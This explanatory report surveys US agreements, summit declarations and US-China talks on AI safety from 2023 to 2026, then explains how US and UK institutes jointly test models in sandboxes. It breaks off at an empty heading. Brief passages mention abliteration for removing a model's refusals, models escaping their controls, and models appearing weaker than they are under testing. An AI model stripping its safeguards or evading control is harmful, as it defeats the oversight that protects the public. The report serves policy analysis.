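# US Agreements and Joint Statements with Other Countries on AI Safety

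## The kinds of agreement and what it means to constrain a rival

Since 2023 the United States has made agreements and joint statements with other governments about the safety and security of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under some, government scientists test AI models together. Others concern the chips and other supplies AI depends on. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warnings about serious accidents. The United States has also not signed at least one text that many of its allies signed.

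Most of the partners are US allies. China, which American officials regard as their main competitor in AI, has joined only a few of the arrangements, and Russia hardly any. It is therefore not obvious that the arrangements have affected AI development in rival states. Judging whether they have requires knowing how much each kind of agreement obliges its parties to do and what would count as a constraint on a rival.

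### The instruments, from treaty to spoken understanding

In American usage, a treaty is an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate approves and the president then ratifies. (International lawyers use the word for any binding agreement between states.) Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide from the research service of the US Congress, that a treaty binds the United States under international law, and that American courts can apply some treaty provisions directly, while others need an act of Congress first. Mulligan adds that the Constitution includes a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them, and that during the twentieth century presidents began regularly ending treaties on their own, and Congress mostly let them.

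A treaty is easier to leave than its formality suggests, and its extra legal force is mostly international. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* points out that Congress can pass a law that overrides a treaty inside the United States, but the country would then be in breach of its duty to the treaty partner. None of the AI arrangements in the timeline below is a treaty. A binding deal with China to limit military AI might have to be one, because the Senate has declared that it will consider militarily significant cuts in American armaments only as treaties. It is unclear whether a limit on software would count as such a cut.

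An executive agreement binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, but the president makes it without a Senate vote. Most binding American agreements now take this form, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. If a president made the agreement on his own constitutional authority, he or his successor can end it on the same authority. If the agreement rests on an act of Congress, that act may set the terms of exit. When it doesn't, whether the president can withdraw without Congress is disputed. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2018 that President Donald Trump could do so from the North American trade agreement, but several scholars disagreed, and no court ever ruled on the question.

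Nearly all of the AI record consists of instruments that rank below these. A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement between two governments or agencies to work together, usually without legal force. Under State Department rules, as Mulligan explains, officials presume that an international arrangement is binding unless it says otherwise or there is other clear evidence that the parties intended something else. A memorandum's title is therefore weak evidence of its legal status, and the first thing to check is whether the text disclaims legal obligation. If it does, each side has agreed only to try, and a new administration can abandon the effort without breaking any law.

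A joint statement, or declaration, commits governments to even less: several of them issue one text that sets out shared views or intentions. There is normally nothing to withdraw from, and a new administration can decline to repeat the words. Such texts can still carry moral and political weight. Mulligan's example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states on both sides of the Cold War accepted non-binding provisions on borders and human rights. In 1969 a Senate committee warned of "commitment by accretion", in which presidents could repeat a pledge so often that the country came to feel bound by it. Supporters of AI declarations are more likely to hope for this effect.

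The weakest instrument is an oral understanding that only one side reports. Either government could drop it by never mentioning it again. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview he applied the rule only to a "major military operation". Without a text, nobody can say which of these rules the presidents accepted, if either. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for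 the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a broader phrase that does not mention armed forces.

Some arrangements fall between these types. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 closed without a formal AI agreement, but both governments then announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Two matching announcements are better evidence than an interview with one official, though the two sides have yet to write down how the channel would work.

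A 2022 law, in force since September 2023, requires the executive branch to report to Congress and publish non-binding instruments that could significantly affect US foreign policy. It exempts those made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a non-binding arrangement between militaries about AI weapons could stay out of public view.

### Who acts for the United States

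The White House sets the policy, largely through executive orders, which are the president's written instructions to federal agencies. The latest order on safety testing, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dates from June 2. In its opening section, Trump attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026); earlier drafts had 90 days. In October Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

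The State Department handles diplomacy and keeps the record of international agreements. The Commerce Department writes the export controls, which ban or require licences for the sale of listed goods, software or services to listed countries or buyers. The Treasury has become the public voice of the China talks. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes a November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the dialogue as work begun at Trump's direction. The Treasury therefore talks to Beijing about AI safety, while Commerce decides which chips Chinese companies can buy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Commerce tightened the chip rules, and Bessent, who had earlier voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, afterwards played them down.

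Commerce also houses the unit that tests advanced AI models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had made a similar change that February, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By October 2026 the American unit had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. CNA still describes its job as evaluating advanced models for safety and capabilities, though its name no longer includes "safety". The article also relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, after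 trouble coordinating with Commerce.

The newest name comes from a change in official vocabulary. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that Washington would say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of artificial intelligence because, he said, "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal (Sputnik, *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). An executive order issued within days defined SI as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). That definition may not last, since Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). The State Department has adopted the term in speeches, websites and job titles but kept the old wording in legal language (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’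 wording across all official communications*, 2026).

The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China covers AI in general. Researchers already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that outdoes humans at every mental task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) observes, so the name can mislead readers. The White House said in September that Xi had agreed to the new term "Super Intelligence", but two months later Global Times was still printing "artificial intelligence" in its account of his remarks.

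### From Biden to Trump

President Joe Biden's administration worked mainly through summit declarations and technical ties between safety institutes. The Trump administration has preferred to export American technology and organise supply chains with friendly countries. In 2026 it began to deal directly with Xi, whom Trump met three times between May and November.

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs an executive order on AI, an attempt to use the technology's capabilities while protecting Americans from its risks, in the description of Groll and Vasquez (2023), in *White House executive order on AI seeks to address security risks*.
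- November 2023: The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain.
- April 2024: The United States and Britain sign a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced AI models.
- January 2025: Trump returns to office and ends Biden's AI policies, "overreaching and harmful" ones in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
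- February 2025: The United States declines to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
- July 2025: Trump releases an AI Action Plan and orders the creation of an American AI Exports Program, which HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes.
- December 2025: Washington launches Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperates on the supply chains behind AI.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree that their governments will hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.
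- September 2026: At a summit in Washington the two governments agree to set up the AI incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen, and Bessent reports the understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expects their next meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

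### Four ways to constrain a rival

An agreement constrains a rival if the rival's AI development is slower, narrower or more cautious than it would have been without the agreement. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the agreement, so the evidence has to come from timing, from documentary records and from ruling out other explanations. An agreement might have such an effect in four ways, which require different evidence.

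The most direct constraint on a rival is a promise by the rival itself. This requires the rival to be a party to the agreement, which excludes most of what the United States has agreed with its allies. Evidence of such a constraint would include a text, or at least matching accounts from both governments. It would also show the rival giving up something it was doing or was about to do, since a promise to refrain from something it never planned does not constrain it. The Shenzhen understanding is a poor candidate on both counts, because the two governments' accounts differ in scope and an outsider can rarely tell whether a human officer took part in a military decision.

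Denial, in which the United States and its partners withhold chips, chipmaking tools or access to advanced AI models, does not require the rival's consent. The United States can block sales of American chips under its own rules, without any agreement, and the Commerce rules of November 2026 are an example. It is therefore easy to credit an agreement with effects that came from US rules alone. An agreement can add an ally's refusal to sell what the ally controls. Showing that this constrained a rival would require evidence that a partner tightened its rules because of the agreement, that less then reached the rival, and that smuggling, rented computing power or home-made substitutes did not fill the gap.

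Low sales alone are not evidence that China is being denied a chip, because China may be allowed to buy it and choose not to. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, as China tried to build its own supply.

A rival may also adopt a norm or technical standard that others have agreed on, whether or not it signed anything. Suppose the allies' institutes agree on a way to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and Chinese regulators or companies then adopt it. Evidence of this would be a Chinese rule or a company's published procedure that follows the allied method in substance, appears after it, and makes developers do something they would rather skip. Similar wording is weaker evidence. For example, Chinese and American officials both say that humans should stay in control of AI,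 but they could easily have reached that view independently.

Finally, the rival may learn something that changes its conduct, such as that a certain kind of model has escaped its controls or that a test has exposed a danger its own engineers missed. Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that before the incident channel could exist, each country would need a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. He said the two countries would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Technical staff would probably have to run the channel.

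The best evidence that this fourth way works would be a warning from one side that the other acted on, for example by withdrawing a model or closing a security hole. The existence of a hotline is much weaker evidence. Beijing suspended a military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and the two countries made little use of it after restoring it in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Sharing information can also be harmful, because a detailed account of how an AI agent broke into a network helps both defenders and anyone who wants to build such an agent. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

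## Summit and United Nations declarations on AI safety

Any promise of restraint by a rival is most likely to be in the declarations on civilian AI that governments have issued since 2023 at summits, in the G7 (seven large democracies, including the United States) and at the United Nations. China has endorsed several of them. What a government has promised by endorsing a declaration depends on the verbs. It makes a promise if it "commits to" testing AI models, but not if it only "recognises the importance" of testing them. Outsiders can check a promise only if the text specifies who must act, what they must do and by when.

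| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | Adopted | Not a G7 member |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI | March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
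| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| Vote on the UN scientific panel | February 2026 | Against | In favour |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris declaration | November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The United States and China both endorsed three of these texts: the Bletchley declaration, the General Assembly resolution and the New Delhi declaration. None sets a deadline for either government to take a specific step. The texts from Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2026 contain more specific promises, but the Chinese government signed neither.

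### From Hiroshima to Seoul

The G7 issued the first of these declarations on October 30, 2023, under Japan's presidency. It was a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and it grew out of talks known as the Hiroshima process. The code lists eleven actions. They include testing systems before and after release, using outside testers as well as the developer's own staff, publishing what the systems can and cannot do, and sharing information about incidents. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common questionnaire on how they follow the code. Outsiders can see which companies have answered, but the answers are self-reported.

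Two days after the G7 published its code, delegates met at Bletchley Park, north of London. The European Union (EU) and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the resulting declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but were vaguer about what to do. The signatories "affirm" that developers have a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of such models, and "encourage" them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities, but no developer signed. China's signature was valuable mainly because Beijing accepted the same description of the danger as Washington, though it did not agree to any limits on AI.

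On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with several leading AI companies that governments should have a role in testing new models both before and after release.

The United States proposed the General Assembly resolution of March 21, 2024. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. It covers only non-military AI, and much of it concerns poorer countries' access to the technology. On safety, it mostly "encourages" states to promote measures such as testing AI systems before deployment. Its strongest provision "calls upon" states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. The United States and China would presumably disagree about which systems those are, and the resolution does not assign anyone to decide.

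At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the EU signed a declaration that largely continued the Bletchley agenda. One of two more substantive texts from the summit was a ministerial statement in which 27 countries and the EU undertook to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning levels of capability that would be too dangerous without safeguards. One example was a model that gave substantial help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement. The ministers committed to having proposals ready for the following summit, in Paris, but they did not keep that commitment, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

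Sixteen companies initially signed the other text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American and one, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Each promised to assess its models' risks before release and to publish, by the Paris summit, a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not bring its risk below the company's own threshold. The promise to publish is easy to check, and several signatories had no framework by the deadline. The other promises are harder to check because each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it. Even so, Zhipu's signature is the closest these early texts come to a specific promise by a Chinese developer.

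### A convention that the United States signed

One civilian text, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is a treaty under international law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on September 5, 2024, and the Biden administration signed it that day. The convention requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to have measures for identifying and reducing risks, and to report periodically to a conference of the parties. Where appropriate, they must also require tests of AI systems before first use.

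The convention has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It covers public authorities and private firms that act for them. For other companies, each party may choose between applying the convention's own rules and taking "other appropriate measures". That choice would let the United States join without passing a general law on private AI developers.

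Biden left office without ratifying the convention. A state that has only signed a treaty has, at most, a duty not to defeat its purpose until the state decides whether to ratify. The Trump administration's attitude to international AI rules makes ratification very unlikely in the near future. Even if the US ratified it, the convention would not bind its rivals China, which did not sign, or Russia, which has been outside the Council of Europe since its expulsion in 2022.

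### The refusals of 2025

The third summit met in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed the final statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not sign. Russia is not on the list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada published.

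The Paris statement was a non-binding pledge that covered many aims besides safety. Signatories agreed to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*, and to make it sustainable for people and the planet. According to ThePrint, they also underlined "the need for a global reflection" on questions including safety, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

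The United States gave no clear reason for refusing to sign, NBC Los Angeles reported. A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, complained that the text had dropped safety and said it almost looked like an attempt to undo Bletchley. *Frente a los riesgos, volver a poner la seguridad*, a TV BUS opinion piece that quotes him, makes the same charge. Britain's refusal should not be read as agreement with the American one, since Britain objected partly because it found the statement too weak on security. Britain did sign the much narrower Paris text of November 2026.

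In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The General Assembly had created a scientific panel in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and in February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

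The panel can publish assessments but cannot regulate anyone, so the United States objected more to where such work happens than to the panel's powers. Almost no other country voted with the United States, and China and Russia voted in favor.

### New Delhi, Evian and the Security Council

A few days after the panel vote, India hosted the fourth summit, in New Delhi. Kratsios repeated there that his government rejected global governance of AI. The United States nevertheless endorsed the final declaration, as did China. The declaration is voluntary and has seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras", including safe AI and the "democratisation" of AI resources. It also welcomes several projects that countries may join, including a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI.

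The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an independent think tank that works on the major risks of AI, titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). That description seems fair. The lack of constraints may also explain the American endorsement, since a government that objects to international control loses nothing by signing a text without any. But the Paris statement of 2025 was nearly as weak, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The new administration never said why it refused to sign the Paris statement, but it may have disliked the language about inclusion and sustainability or wanted to mark a break with Biden.

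France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and tried to revive the group's work on AI safety. TV BUS's *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!*, another opinion piece, traces a decline in that work from the Hiroshima code to the 2025 Kananaskis summit, where the leaders' text treated trust in AI largely as a way of reassuring customers. In May 2026 the group's digital ministers said they wanted AI to be safe and responsible and also wanted to speed up its adoption. They welcomed a few more company signatures to the Hiroshima process, which the piece presents as a sign that nothing else had progressed.

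Political leaders met the heads of AI companies at the Evian summit on June 17. In September and October, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought commitments to a high-level G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She told the French Senate that the United States was not ready to join the other six G7 members in a joint statement and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to Politico Europe and UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). After a virtual meeting on October 20, France published a summary in its own name as G7 president, which mentioned the group only as something to consider. Le Hénanff intended to raise the proposal again in December.

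On September 21, around the UN's annual gathering in New York, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign the call, which is probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that France and its partners credited as groundwork in November. Two days later the Security Council met on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, spoke there, according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026).

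### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On November 9 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relays the French presidency's account, reports that leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part. Bessent represented the United States. The meeting ended with a declaration known as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

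The list of signatories in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes all eight of those governments and France. The United States is the only national government that the French presidency named as present but that is not on the list. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that Google, Meta and China did not sign. Germany and Italy are not on the list either, although according to Le Hénanff they had been ready to join a G7 statement. A German developer (Black Forest Labs) and an Italian one (Domyn) did sign.

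Counts differ between copies because the declaration remains open to new signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI of Japan. It also names four civil society supporters, including LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Canadian copy omits one substantive word, "verification", which the French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version include among the areas that urgently need results. The word appears only once in those versions, and the signatories set out no procedure for checking on one another.

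Governments, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over the models. The existing network of government AI institutes can help make results comparable. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

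The repository is the easiest item here to check, because anyone can see in a year whether it exists. But the signatories set no date for it, and whoever holds a finding can presumably withhold it as sensitive. The results that matter most for security, such as how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, are the most likely to stay private, often for good reason.

**Standards and shutdown mechanisms.** The most forceful sentence in the declaration is "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". These standards are the ones that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so the strength of the commitment varies by country. In the EU, the AI Act already obliges makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. In the United States, Trump's order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give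 the government early access. The "we" also covers both governments and companies, so it is unclear who is responsible for ensuring compliance.

Developers also promise to disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and which risks are known, and to put in place ways to shut down a model "within their control". The shutdown promise applies during training and internal use, which is useful because a model can do damage inside a company's own systems or escape from them before any release. Outsiders can check the disclosures, but only the company, or an evaluator it lets in, can find out whether a shutdown mechanism works.

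The words "within their control" matter for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies that other people run. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which finds and deletes the internal pattern behind the model's refusals. The developers who signed "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it, but do not promise any particular remedy.

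**Incident reporting.** The heading commits the signatories to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the text under it is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, so that they classify incidents in the same way and share timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Although the nine governments are friendly, they have not yet agreed on what counts as serious, a difficulty the US–China incident channel also faces.

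The governments' only firm promise in this part is to offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone can check whether each of the nine governments has one.

The French presidency describes the commitments in firmer terms than the declaration does. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) announces commitments to "actions concrètes" (concrete actions). According to the presidency's account, as relayed by ABC Color, policymakers committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. In the declaration, they "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to do so. The presidency's account also says that developers agreed to make evaluation by independent experts possible, while the declaration says they support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line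 with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside evaluation today could follow that wording without changing anything. The communiqué also gives no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out.

### Testing before release, from Bletchley to Paris

All these texts include the idea that powerful models should be tested before public release, and how they word it is a fair measure of whether they have become firmer.

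In the Bletchley Declaration, governments affirmed that developers had a special responsibility for safety, "including through systems for safety testing". The developers, who would do the testing, did not sign the declaration. It did not specify when the tests should happen, who should see the results or what should follow from a bad one. A separate agreement on the second day covered testing before release, but only in general terms, and China did not join it.

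At Seoul, the companies themselves undertook to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The bigger change was that test results could now prevent a release, because each company promised not to release a model whose risks stayed above its threshold despite every safeguard. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by a set deadline.

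The Paris text covers both governments and companies and is firmer than Seoul in some respects. The promise to comply with safety standards now includes independent evaluation, and national authorities are to oversee compliance. The parties also agreed to publish findings in a form that allows comparison between models, and the shutdown promise covers training and internal use. In other respects the text is weaker than Seoul. It has no thresholds, no deadline and no promise to hold back a model that fails. Its standards apply "across the model lifecycle", but it doesn't specifically require a test before release. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork and don't withdraw them, so the older, stricter promise still applies to companies that signed both, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

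Testing procedures have therefore become firmer since Seoul, but the consequences of failing a test have not. Participation also shrank, from 28 signatory countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, to nine at Paris, including neither. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Zhipu all made the Seoul commitments, but none is on the Paris list. The provision on testing began as a sentence that a rival's government had endorsed, and is now a procedure that the rival's developers can observe but are not part of.

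### The American objections and the replies

The US government does not appear to have explained publicly why it stayed out of the Paris declaration. The closest thing to a reason is an anonymous White House official's comment to Politico Europe about the French proposal for a G7 testing group, a separate text on the same subjects and from the same sponsor. The official called the proposal a vaguely defined framework and said the administration was concerned about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

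Vice President JD Vance first made the broader case in his speech at the 2025 summit, and much of it was about innovation. He said too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that he put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration* quotes him as wanting international regimes that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", so he did not reject international rules altogether.

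European leaders conceded part of this. Macron said that France had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" by simplifying its rules, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, complained of too much overlapping regulation. But the laws Vance singled out, the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection regulation, bind companies and carry fines. His argument was a reasonable one to make about European law, but it does little to explain why the United States would refuse to sign the Paris statement, which neither bound companies nor carried fines.

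US officials also raised concerns about sovereignty. According to Computer Weekly, Vance said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and that America "cannot and will not accept that". Kratsios argued more broadly at the UN that decisions about AI should stay with nations rather than pass to international bodies.

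The Paris declaration of 2026 leaves the standards with national authorities, so on paper it gives no one else power over American companies. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported. A better sovereignty argument, which American officials don't seem to have made about this text, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have made promises in a document whose government signatories are all foreign. Those governments may later cite the promises when they write binding rules, and the United States will have had less say over the wording than if it had signed.

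Vance also worried about which other countries sign these agreements. American AI, he said, "will not be co-opted into a tool for authoritarian censorship", and he warned against working with authoritarian governments, which eWeek reads as a reference to China. The fear is that a rival will use a shared text to shape the rules in its favour, or will sign and then ignore rules that the United States follows. This fear has some basis at the UN, where China and Russia have votes and backed the scientific panel. It cannot explain November 2026, because China was not among the signatories at Paris. It is also hard to reconcile with the American endorsement at New Delhi, where China was a signatory, and with Trump's AI talks with Xi.

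The signatories answer that the risks cross borders regardless of what anyone decides about governance. They declared at Paris that no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone, and that developers also need a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Macron had made a similar point in 2025, saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of UK AISI, and he plans to put AI near the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 in 2027.

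Three leading American developers signed the declaration, which supports this view, since they would bear much of the burden and evidently don't expect it to do them serious harm. But they may have signed because it requires little that they weren't already doing.

CeSIA takes that second view, saying that the declaration lacks teeth, Stanciuc reports. The article also notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk. As an alternative, CeSIA helped launch an appeal in September 2025 for an international agreement on verifiable "red lines" by the end of 2026. Génération-NT's *IA hors de contrôle* lists some of the proposed prohibitions: no AI should launch nuclear weapons, copy itself without human control or carry out mass surveillance. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of CeSIA argued that nations which cannot agree on what they want to do with AI should at least agree on what it must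 never do. The appeal's backers, who included researchers, staff of leading AI companies and some 70 organisations, also wanted an independent world body to monitor compliance.

The Paris text falls well short of that standard. It has no prohibitions and no inspectors, and its signatories adopted it seven weeks before the appeal's deadline. But prohibitions that only nine governments accepted would leave out the two countries that matter most, and Kratsios told the Security Council that his government would reject a world body with real powers. The White House official and CeSIA both found a French-led scheme too loose. The official preferred to leave the work to a national task force, while CeSIA wanted a treaty that would bind both the United States and China.

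## Technical agreements between allied agencies and the joint tests run under them

The Paris signatories want common tests for advanced AI models. Government scientists in allied countries have been trying to develop such tests since 2024, under agreements that are also non-binding. These agreements are easier to judge than the declarations because the scientists publish test reports and AI companies sometimes disclose what they fixed. The United States led much of this work at first and is still involved, but in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American companies to keep new models from British testers until its own agencies had finished with them.

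### The memorandum between Washington and London

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British technology secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on April 1, 2024, covering cooperation between the two countries' AI safety institutes (later CAISI and UK AISI). Donelan reported the agreement to Parliament in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024).

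Nearly every item in the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), begins with some form of "intend to". The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing models, do research together and explore exchanging staff. They would share information as far as national laws and their contracts allowed. The easiest item to check was an intention to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, though it had no deadline. The institutes went further and tested two models before their public release.

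The institutes' access to companies' unreleased models came from separate voluntary agreements with the developers, not from the memorandum. When the American institute signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, NIST said it planned to give the companies safety feedback "in close collaboration" with its British partner. A joint test can therefore go ahead only while both governments and the company choose to cooperate.

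### How a joint test works

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure in their report on the first joint test. The developer gives the institutes access to a model for a limited period before release. Staff run trial versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that make the model seem weaker than it is. They then adjust the prompts and the software, run the full set of tests and write up the results. The developer sees initial findings before it releases the model.

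In many of the tests the model works as an agent, using software tools to take a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model proposes an action, such as running a command. The software carries it out inside a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next step. This continues until the model solves the task or reaches the step limit.

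A common score is Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. This suits hacking tasks, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. The institutes also report a standard error, which is the spread of scores across tasks divided by roughly the square root of the number of tasks. If a model solves about a third of 40 tasks, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models is very weak evidence that one is better.

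The word "joint" slightly overstates the collaboration, since each institute ran its own tests and the two discussed methods and how to interpret the findings. This approach covers more ground than one institute could alone, but it does not provide the independent check of both running the same test separately. The institutes also warned against reading the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

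### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

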